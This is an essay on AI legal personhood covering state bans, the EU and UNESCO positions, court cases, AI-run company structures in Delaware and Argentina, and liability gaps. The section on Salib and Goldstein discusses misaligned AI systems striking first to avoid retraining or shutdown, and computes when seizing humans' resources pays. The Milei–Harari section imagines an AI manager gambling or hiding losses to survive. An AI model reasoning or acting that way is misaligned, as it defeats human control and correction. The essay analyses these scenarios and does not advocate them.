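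Other things clearly fall outside the bans. A program can change people's legal position without having any rights of its own, as the credit-limit example showed. An AI system may also run a company that is a legal person. A state could punish cruelty to AI systems without making them persons, as it does with cruelty to dogs. A state statute has no effect on federal law, which governs patents, copyright and the constitutional right to free speech.

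Supporters also want to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". A ban removes one version of this defence, since a company can't name its chatbot as the party that owes the money, but it doesn't determine which human or company should pay instead.

### Legislating about consciousness

Some of the bills cover consciousness as well as legal status. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, no AI system may be "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". When someone asked the sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans bear the image of God.

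Lawmakers can deny AI legal personhood without declaring that it has no feelings. A parliament can decide who may own land, as it does when it creates a type of company, whether or not the owner has feelings. Such a declaration adds nothing to the rule and exposes it to refutation. Tony Rost notes in The Regulatory Review that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

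Rost would add either a sunset clause, under which a ban lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a compulsory review if a scientific body reports that the evidence has changed. He compares the bills with a 1996 amendment that barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control, after which funding for gun research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose because, as he acknowledges, the AI bills don't restrict research funding. His remedy still fits the irreversibility argument, which supports a ban only while the uncertainty lasts.

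A scientific trigger may be harder to operate than he suggests. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can establish by itself that a machine is conscious, because someone must still decide whether the measured quality amounts to consciousness. They regard the dispute as a proxy for one over moral and legal protection. If they are right, the review body would be making a political judgement in scientific language. A plain sunset clause avoids this by returning the decision to legislators.

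### Europe's electronic persons

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to examine several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a new legal status under which the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

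The Parliament made this proposal because it was concerned that a responsibility gap could affect accident victims, and the proposal had little to do with what robots deserved. Chesterman mentions a similar idea for driverless cars, an "automated driving system entity" with enough legal personality to be held responsible for a crash. By contrast, arguments for AI rights usually resemble those for animals, trees and fetuses and present each new right as a further step in the law's moral progress, as *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes.

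In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and they found no legal model that would work. They objected that treating a robot like a natural person would give it claims to dignity and citizenship. They rejected the company model because it relies on people to represent and direct the company, and the trust model, in which one party manages property for another, because it ultimately depends on a human trustee.

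A simpler objection is that an electronic person could pay victims only with money somebody had given it, so a careful legislature would have to make manufacturers or owners contribute to a fund or buy insurance. The victim could then claim directly from the insurer. The robot's legal personality would serve no further purpose, except perhaps to let the manufacturer argue that its own liability ends with the contribution.

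The EU dropped the idea quite quickly. Liability experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the people and organisations that develop, sell and use AI.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took the same position worldwide in November 2021, when its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The recommendation asks governments to ensure that ultimate responsibility always lies "with natural or legal persons" and adds that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". It isn't binding. It also allows ultimate responsibility to rest with a company, so it doesn't guarantee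 that a human is responsible if the company has no humans in it.

### Courts that need no ban

Judges have refused AI systems legal positions even without a statute on AI personhood. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought the best-known cases. He applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor and claiming the patents for himself as DABUS's owner.

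A US appeals court rejected Thaler's application naming DABUS as the inventor in 2022 because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court took to mean a human. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 and also held that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to what it had produced. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications.

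Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems as the author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a machine is not an "author" under the Copyright Act, a ruling Liebman notes in his survey of AI's legal position. The court reasoned that other rules in the Act make no sense if the author is a machine. Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright also generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and the Act provides for the author's widow or widower and children. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

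None of these judges had to decide whether AI could ever be a legal person. They interpreted the wording of particular statutes, which legislators could change. Denying rights to an AI system also does not determine who, if anyone, owns the rights in what it produces. Thaler's picture has no copyright owner in the United States because he had insisted that no human made it. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright in an AI-generated picture to the man who had chosen the prompts and settings, although it agreed that the software could not be an author.

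The Florida case against Character.AI was more difficult because it was about free speech. The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could raise that right on their behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The ruling was preliminary, and no higher court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

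Other companies can still use the argument. According to Schneier, OpenAI has used it against the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, pleading that their claims would restrain protected speech. In the same filing, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as offered "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Idaho's ban would not have affected either case, because a company can get constitutional protection for a machine's output by relying on the rights of people.

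### *The Rights Monster*

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), the most recent general case against AI personhood, treats natural and juristic personhood as separate routes by which AI might acquire rights, and argues that lawmakers should close both. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

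Natural personhood carries rights that no state may take away. Hoel and Aguirre argue that people have such rights because each person is a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. To qualify, an AI system would therefore need a unified consciousness that endures over time and includes something like joy and pain. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes any consciousness unlikely. They add that even if today's systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, and that the "swarm-like" character of the leading systems makes this problem worse.

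If a company runs a thousand copies of a model and one copy signs a lease, it is unclear whether the other 999 owe the rent, or whether anyone still owes it once the company shuts that copy down an hour later. This swarm problem is worse for voting. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that AI systems with a vote could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

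This is a good argument against giving AI property or votes, which require a stable holder whom others can identify and count. It is a weaker argument against protecting AI from cruelty. If a copy that existed for only an hour suffered, the suffering would matter even though no lasting person had it, and most people accept something similar about mice. The argument also depends on engineering choices, since a developer could build one agent that runs alone for years with a continuous memory.

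The argument against making AI a juristic person is about consequences. Hoel describes rights as freedom from control and powers to act, so giving AI rights means losing control of it. He and Aguirre also expect almost any right to lead to more. People see AI systems as human more easily than they see companies that way, and AI systems can argue for themselves. If AI could run a company without people, it could use all the rights that companies have accumulated, including the right to spend money to influence elections.

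The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. US companies acquired rights one after another, often from judges reasoning by analogy, and Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects similar analogies to lead towards some recognition of AI. But after several centuries no company can vote in a general election, and the rivers and temples that are legal persons have not gained further rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights. Moving from thin to thick takes further decisions, which people can refuse to make. The prediction is more convincing if AI systems become very persuasive, because they would then be influencing the people who make those decisions. State bans offer limited protection,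 since the most valuable corporate rights came from federal courts interpreting the US Constitution.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, and that the systems be registered and produce decisions a court can read, so that nobody can use them to avoid liability. A legislator could adopt these measures with any view about machine minds, or none. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) also worry that robot rights would protect companies from accountability, but they go further and argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

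The remaining, more speculative recommendation is that developers use "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If this worked, it would remove the objection that human primacy is a prejudice. But developers would first have to know which designs prevent consciousness, and a wrong theory would lead people to confidently mistreat something that could suffer. Naaman and Pasquale's point about tests counts as much against certifying that a system lacks consciousness as against certifying that it has it.

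### Rights as a reason for AI to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, share the fear of losing control but recommend almost the opposite. They think AI companies may build systems with human-level abilities that make and carry out long-term plans, and that by default these systems will have goals people do not want. Humans and AI would then compete, and the competition could become violent.

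The law currently treats an AI system as property. If its owner discovers that it has the wrong goals, the owner will retrain it or shut it down, so the system has a reason to act first. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to act before the system does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace, but each does better by attacking whether or not the other does.

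Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by letting such systems make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for wrongs done to them. People and AI could then make many small deals over time, so an attack by either side would end a profitable relationship. They don't propose giving AI the vote. They accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict, and consider adding legal duties for AI.

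A simplified example with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Trade is worth 1 unit a year to an AI system, which values each year at 95% of the one before. All future trade is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 units. Seizing everything people own would be worth 100 units, but the attempt succeeds only with probability *q*, and failure leaves the system with nothing. It prefers to trade if 100*q* is less than 20, meaning *q* is below 20%. If the system has no rights, trade is worth nothing to it, so even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

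The value of *q* rises as AI becomes more capable. It may also rise because of the rights themselves, since an AI system with property can buy computing power, security and political influence. A deal that holds at first may therefore fail years later, once the system is rich.

The argument also depends on how long an AI system expects to keep running. Developers replace their models often, and a system that expects to exist for only one more year has 1 unit of trade to lose, which lowers the threshold for *q* from 20% to 1%. For the argument to work, people would have to let AI systems with the wrong goals keep running for a long time. The swarm problem also applies, because people can't rely much on a promise if the copy that made it is gone when the work is due.

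The principle of comparative advantage doesn't rule out the danger that a stronger party will take the land and power stations a weaker one is using. Economists might cite the principle to argue that trade always benefits both parties, since both gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. But it compares trade with no trade, not with taking the weaker party's resources.

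An AI system would also have to believe that its rights would last. A legislature can revoke property rights it has granted, and a capable system would presumably know that Tennessee's House had voted 93 to 2 to deny AI systems legal personhood.

Salib and Goldstein's argument for letting AI own property works best for AI that is roughly as powerful as people, keeps the same identity for years and trusts the courts. It doesn't work for a superintelligence. Much of their disagreement with Hoel and Aguirre is about whether people can keep control. If people can reliably shut down a system with bad goals, giving it property in return for its cooperation is a needless risk. If they can't, a ban on personhood won't protect them, because a system prepared to use force can hold property without a court's recognition. The proposal is useful between these two situations, and nobody knows how long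 such a period would last.

### Between a thing and a person

Lawmakers could also give AI some features of personhood and withhold others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, recommends this approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, and proposes dividing the bundle differently for each context. For example, the law might let people sue a trading agent for up to the value of a deposit but not let the agent own land.

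Chinese lawyers have debated such statuses since at least 2017. That year, Yuan Zeng argued that AI should have a legal personality, but a limited one, because it can bear the consequences of its actions only to a small extent. In 2018 the civil lawyer Yang Lixin suggested that robots have an "artificial quasi-personality" but are still legally things. Another Chinese proposal would treat an AI system as a fictional person with limited rights, give it a human supervisor and set out a procedure for terminating it.

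The termination procedure answers one of the main fears about AI rights, that an AI system with rights could not be switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this problem does not arise for juristic persons, because the state can already dissolve a corporation at its discretion. Only an AI system with the status of a natural person would have a claim not to be switched off, and the paper proposes using due process and the balancing of rights to reconcile that claim with an off-switch. However, dissolving a company ends its legal existence but does not stop the software, which can keep running on rented servers. A termination procedure for AI would have to stop the program as well as cancel the registration.

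If the human supervisor approves what the system does and answers for the result, the arrangement looks much like a person using a tool, and it is hard to see what the fictional person adds. If the supervisor only watches, the system needs its own money to pay for harm, and the arrangement has the same problem as Europe's electronic persons.

Other Chinese lawyers reply that robots resemble animals more than companies. A company acts only through people, but a dog can bite without any person deciding that it should, and its owner cannot fully predict what it will do. Legal systems deal with this without making the dog a person. They make its keeper pay for the harm, license dangerous breeds, allow officials to destroy an animal that attacks people, and punish cruelty. German law states that animals are not things, but applies the rules on things to them unless another law provides otherwise.

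Autonomous AI is more like an animal than a corporation in this respect, and animal law shows that a legislature can protect animals, control them and hold their keepers liable without making them legal persons. The comparison has limits, because an AI system, unlike a dog, could negotiate a loan or make thousands of copies of itself, and its keeper is less likely to know where it is.

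## Companies run by AI

A ban on AI personhood does not affect companies, which are already legal persons. Software that decides what a company does can use all the company's rights without holding any itself. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the employees. If Luna orders too many candles, the company behind the shop owes the supplier. A ban on AI personhood like Idaho's would not change this, because Luna is never a legal party.

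This is tolerable in an ordinary company because people own the company. Shareholders who dislike what the software does can replace it, or close the company and take out the money. If a company has no shareholders left, an AI system running it comes much closer to having the company's rights for itself.

### An LLC with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in several articles from 2014 onwards that American law already allows this. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, a popular form for small businesses. The owners of an LLC are its members, who normally lose no more than they invested, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. Bayern's argument relies on that freedom of contract:

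1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the LLC will continue if it has no members.
4. She puts money into the LLC and resigns.

The LLC still exists and has a bank balance, and its constitution requires it to follow the software. Nobody owns the LLC, so nobody can dismiss the software or withdraw the money. The AI system has not become a legal person at any step.

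The third step is the doubtful one. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, because it is not on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change. A sceptical judge could reply that the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd for such an agreement to govern a company without members. A variant avoids the 90-day rule. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then has a member, although no human owns either. Idaho and Utah, which both ban AI personhood, base their LLC laws on this model act.

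No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement, and both face practical obstacles. An American bank, for example, has to identify a human who controls a company before opening its account. Few founders would want to give a business away, though an enthusiast might, and so might a criminal who wants money laundered by an AI that can't be arrested. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki raised the risk of criminal use in reply to Bayern. According to Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, LoPucki warned that such "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would undermine democratic control. Brensing thinks newer laws have partly met these concerns, and cites the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report the humans who own or control them. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in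 the United States from that duty, so the act now does little about an American LLC with no members.

### Rules that require a human director

Removing the people from a corporation is harder. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, so the others can be companies. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that required all directors to be human, but governments did not implement it for at least a decade. These status restrictions keep AI out of an office without mentioning AI.

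Laws that require a human director put a human name on the register, but they don't ensure that this person runs the company. A director could sign whatever the software drafts. In the UK this would breach sections 173 and 174 of the Companies Act 2006, which require directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. But directors owe these duties to the company, so normally the company itself has to sue, or a liquidator once it has failed. A Delaware corporation can also adopt a charter clause that excuses its directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. The requirement is still worth having because it gives a court someone to question and, if necessary, disqualify.

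LLC laws generally have no such rule, which is why Bayern chose the LLC. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* that found no clear legal bar to AI-run companies in several states. John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now heads the AI firm Norm Ai and is promoting a Delaware bill that would remove the doubt. Argentina's government has a bill with a similar purpose.

### Argentina's automated companies

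Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a new companies law on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary. It would replace a 1972 statute. Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* on 4 June, in an article to which his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that the centrepiece was a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but would not need them. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) states that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders, but that a human would be "on the hook for its debts".

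The draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) gives little support to either half of that account. Under article 1, a company exists when one or more persons commit to contributing to it. Article 10 requires the company's articles to identify each of these owners as a human or a juristic person. An AI system is neither, so it cannot own shares. Milei's description is accurate only in the sense that the shareholder may be another company. Article 24 allows one single-member company to own another, so there may be several companies between a company and its nearest human owner.

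The text's new category is the "automated company" (*sociedad automatizada*). Under article 14, a company of any type counts as automated if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and put "Automatizada" in its name.

An automated company has no staff, but it still has an administrator. Article 88 entrusts the management of every company to one or more human or juristic persons, and article 92 requires a juristic person serving as administrator to appoint a human to carry out the role. Article 102 allows administrators to use AI, even to make decisions, but they remain responsible and must configure and supervise the system. Nothing in article 14 exempts automated companies from these rules. One weakness is that, under article 256, the articles of association of a simplified share company,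 the most flexible of the ordinary types, may waive some of the duties that administrators owe to the company, so the founders of an automated company would have an obvious reason to choose that type.

The bill comes closest to allowing a company without people in its rules on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. This is a body whose governance rules are written into software, typically on a blockchain, and whose members hold digital tokens. Under article 258, a DAO may operate wholly autonomously. Articles 258 to 265 set no minimum number of members, and article 1 applies to DAOs only where it is compatible with their form, so a lawyer could argue that a DAO needs no members. It must have a human legal representative, and its software must ensure that only people or companies with verified identities can acquire tokens.

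An automated company pays for the harm its AI systems cause from its own assets. Its owners lose only what they agreed to contribute, unless they chose the "simple company" form or a court holds them personally liable for misusing the company. Administrators pay if they were at fault, but article 101 rules out strict liability and states that they do not guarantee the company's debts. The human "on the hook" in The Next Web's account is the promoter who sets up a DAO. Article 262 gives the promoter unlimited liability, but only for the obligations of forming and registering the DAO, and ends that liability once registration is complete. After that, the legal representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the DAO's articles or instructions.

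The bill was still before Congress on 20 August 2026, when the Senado de Corrientes, a provincial upper house, passed *Resolución Nº 14* asking the province's national senators to seek changes. It objected that the bill intrudes on provincial company registries, and the resolution did not mention AI. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and has "human responsibility" in its title.

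### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

A Delaware committee on the business uses of AI proposed its own legislation in June 2026 (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). The 2 June draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It would allow AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state exempts participants from some of its rules.

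**Sandbox terms.** The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test at most 24. The whole act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would choose the participants and decide which rules to waive, although the agency that enforces a rule could veto its waiver. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil liability would still apply. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate the AI agent, and the Secretary of State could suspend a test and dissolve the company immediately. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court.

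An AIC may do any lawful business except banking, but it may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, excluding individuals. A shop like Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, would therefore not qualify. Press accounts tend to miss this restriction.

**The human role.** While the sandbox lasts, every AIC would belong to another Delaware company or similar body, because only an entity can apply and the applicant has to become the owner, whom the draft calls the member. The chapter on AICs itself allows the member to be a person or a company, which is how press accounts describe the owner. The AI agent is the manager. To fit the usual wording of company law, the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to a manager. It requires a human contact for the regulators and a human representative of the member. If the AI manager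 drops out, the member has to run the business until it appoints another AI agent, which it must do within 30 days.

One AIC may not own another, but an LLC may own one, and no clause requires a human to own or control that LLC. A company built on Bayern's plan could in principle apply, though the committee could refuse it.

**Knowledge and intention.** The draft uses two presumptions to deal with the lack of a guilty mind. It presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent has stored or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and whatever consequences "an ordinarily prudent individual" would have foreseen. A claimant would not have to examine the model to prove intent. Because the standard is human foresight, the presumption of intention might not cover harm that only a machine could have foreseen.

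**Liability.** The member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

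That criticism fits section 81-303, which contains the shield, better than sections 81-402 and 81-403. Those two sections require the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays "adequately capitalized". A creditor can enforce this duty, which an ordinary shareholder does not have. To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must have enough capital for its line of business, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by an amount that the Secretary of State sets.

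**Disclosure.** Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the liability shield applies, that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it. Bystanders whom the AIC harms get no such warning. Records that participants give regulators, including their regular reports, are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional.

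This conflicts with the case for the bill that Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, make in a commentary for Fortune (2026). They argue that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable" and provides a defined party to claim damages from. Under the draft, the conduct would be visible mainly to Patibanda-Sanchez's office. Delaware also has money at stake. According to TechSpot, company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs could add.

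On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents about the plan, including safety assessments and details of industry involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. According to Quinn, the bill was still a draft on 19 November and had not been introduced. TechSpot expects it to be introduced in 2027.

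| | Argentina: automated company | Argentina: DAO | Delaware: AIC in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own it | Humans or juristic persons | Token holders with a verified identity | One Delaware entity |
| Who manages it | A human, or a company acting through one | Software, wholly or partly | An AI agent |
| Which human it needs | An administrator who supervises the AI | A legal representative | A contact and a representative of the owner |
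| Who answers for its debts | The company; administrators if at fault | The DAO; the representative in narrow cases | The company, with a duty on the owner to add capital |
| Permitted business | Anything lawful | Anything lawful | Anything lawful except banking, with business customers only |

The two proposals give humans almost the opposite role from what their reputations suggest. Milei advertises companies without humans, but his proposal would require an automated company to have a human administrator with a duty of supervision. Only Delaware's proposal would make an AI agent the legal manager, although the state's officials stress control and testing.

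### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. According to PYMNTS, he warned that legal status would give non-human agents broad access to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country granting it risked becoming an "AI-state". He also argued that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. According to The Next Web, Harari pointed out that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

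Milei, not Sturzenegger, signed the government's reply of 18 June, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). Its main argument is that Harari's fear strengthens the case for legal personality. A legal person has its own assets, which creditors can find and seize, and identifying the assets attached to the activity matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. Milei would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

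A company creates an identifiable pool of assets, but it also stops creditors from reaching past that pool to the owners. Greater risk is a reason for the pool, as Milei says, but it is also a reason against limiting the owners' liability. Creditors would still have some protection without Milei's law. His article cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California held that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose partners are liable for its debts with everything they own. Milei treats that ruling as the problem his law would solve, but it benefits people to whom a DAO owes money.

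Limited liability can make a risk worthwhile for a company's owners even when it is expected to do more harm than good overall. In a hypothetical example, an AI-run company with $1 million in capital stores medicines for drug wholesalers. Its agent can cut the electricity bill by letting the cold rooms run slightly warmer, which has a 90% chance of earning $300,000 and a 10% chance of spoiling $10 million worth of medicine. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the expected result is 0.9 × $300,000 − 0.1 × $10 million, a loss of $730,000. The owners can lose only their $1 million, so their expected result is 0.9 × $300,000 − 0.1 × $1 million, a gain of $170,000, and an agent that faithfully serves them will let the rooms run warmer.

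Human managers face the same temptation, and Milei is right that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at Enron. But human managers can go to prison. Milei thinks Harari contradicts himself by claiming both that AI is reckless because it cannot be punished and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI amounts to death. Milei argues that if AI fears bankruptcy, AI-run firms will probably be more cautious than human-run ones. That seems plausible while a firm is healthy. But both of Harari's claims can be true, because once a firm is close to failing, a manager that cares only about its own survival has nothing more to lose and a strong incentive to gamble or hide losses.

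Milei's argument about the East India Company is stronger. The Dutch state had granted that company its army and its power to make treaties, which makes it different from a company that a court can dissolve. He also expects AI to produce many small competing firms instead of a few giants. This could be worse for creditors, because an operator could split one dangerous business among a thousand companies with hardly any capital in each.

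### AI companies inside human holding companies

Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, would keep the separate pool of assets but place it under human control. An AI system would run an operating company that could act only for a defined purpose and would belong to a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability and could take back the powers it had given. Brensing takes no position on whether AI is conscious. He reports that a trial with limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

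The argument for this structure starts from the responsibility gap. Rules that make a human responsible for each AI system work as long as that person has some real control over it. Brensing holds that once systems pursue goals by themselves, naming a developer or owner becomes a formality that no longer identifies who made the decision, and the law needs a different kind of defendant. The gap matters less than this suggests, because a dog's keeper is also liable for bites the keeper never decided on. The better reason for the structure is that the holding company can dismiss the AI manager, cap the operating company's spending and close it down, all with powers that shareholder lawyers already understand.

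Two features of existing law are obstacles to Brensing's proposal. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a holding structure alone adds a second layer of limited liability where Brensing wants human responsibility. The holding company would have to guarantee the debts, or a statute would have to make it liable for them. And in some EU countries, including Germany, the managing director of a limited company must be a natural person, so an AI there could only advise a human director who signs for the company.

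Delaware's draft is closer to this model than its publicity suggests, since every AIC in the sandbox would have a parent company. Its financial requirements are stricter than the model's because they include a duty to add capital, but its control requirements are weaker because no clause requires humans to control the parent.

### Who pays for a loss ten times the capital

Suppose the cold rooms do warm up and $10 million worth of medicine spoils. The company has $1 million in cash, no other debts and no insurance. Nobody committed fraud, and storing medicine was the company's stated purpose. This example leaves aside claims against the maker of the AI system, since they would be much the same under every design.

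If the company is **Bayern's LLC without members**, the wholesalers share $1 million and nobody has to pay the other $9 million. The founder resigned long ago and owes nothing as a former member.

With **Argentina's automated company**, the wholesalers again take the $1 million. They can then sue the administrator, who had to configure and supervise the system. If she set no minimum temperature or ignored the alarms, she may owe the remaining $9 million, though hardly any individual could pay it. If she took reasonable care, she owes nothing, and the owners are liable only if they misused the company. With an **Argentine DAO**, the promoter's liability ended at registration, and the representative is liable only in the narrow cases of article 262, so the wholesalers will usually recover just the $1 million.

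**Delaware's AIC** is the hardest case, because the draft supports two readings. The loss leaves the AIC with $1 million in assets and $10 million in liabilities, so it is no longer adequately capitalised. If the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $500,000, its assets must exceed $10.5 million, and on the wholesalers' reading the member has to add more than $9.5 million. The member would reply that it is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" under section 81-303. The wholesalers seem to have the better reading, because creditors would have little need for a power to enforce the duty to add capital if that duty lapsed whenever the company could not pay. But the member can dissolve the AIC at any time, and the draft does not settle whether the duty survives dissolution. Even if the wholesalers win, they get only what the member has, so a member worth $3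 million would bring the total to $4 million.

Under **Brensing's two-tier design**, the wholesalers would get the same $4 million if a holding company worth $3 million had guaranteed the debts, and $1 million if it had not.

| Design | From the company | From others | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | $1m | Nothing | $9m |
| Argentine automated company | $1m | Administrator's own assets, if at fault | Up to $9m |
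| Argentine DAO | $1m | Usually nothing | $9m |
| Delaware AIC, member worth $3m | $1m | $3m if the duty to add capital applies | $6m or $9m |
| Two-tier holding, parent worth $3m | $1m | $3m if the parent guaranteed the debts | $6m or $9m |

The wholesalers would not be paid in full under any of the designs, and putting a human in charge helps them only if that human was careless and has enough money to pay them. They needed the company to have $10 million of insurance or capital before the first delivery. The rule already in Delaware's draft, that an AIC must have sufficient capital for its business, could have required this. A regulator who took sufficient capital to include the value of the goods in the cold rooms would not have let this company open with $1 million.

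## Decisions that only a human may make

An AI agent may run a medicine warehouse, but in most of the world it may not prescribe medicines. Prescribing is one of many acts that the law reserves for humans, however capable machines become. Such a rule makes a particular act unlawful, or without legal effect, unless a human does it, but it doesn't change the machine's legal status.

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) sorts such rules by the question each one settles. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He was responding to Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that justice would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, and he points out that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion. The examples below are his, except the Italian one.

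| Question | A rule that settles it |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | North Carolina reserves surveying to licence holders, and a federal court upheld the rule against drone operators who made maps and models |
| Who must be present? | US freight trains must carry a crew of two |
| Who decides? | In Italian courts, only a judge may decide how the law applies to a case |
| Who controls the machine? | A commercial aircraft needs a pilot and a copilot, even when automated systems do the flying |
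| Who bears responsibility? | A broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms |

These rules reserve different things for people. The copilot rule mainly reserves a seat in the cockpit rather than any judgement, since a copilot may have little to do on an ordinary flight. Licensing rules cover the most people, as Rinehart estimates that about a fifth of all jobs require formal certification. Rules that require a person to be present are the hardest to explain by what machines can't do. Some European freight trains run with a crew of one, and Rhode Island's requirement that grocery shops staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts presumably has little to do with how hard it is to scan groceries.

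The third question matters most for AI's power over people. Lawmakers also find it the hardest to settle, because a human can sign a decision that a machine has in effect already made.

### Automated decisions in EU law

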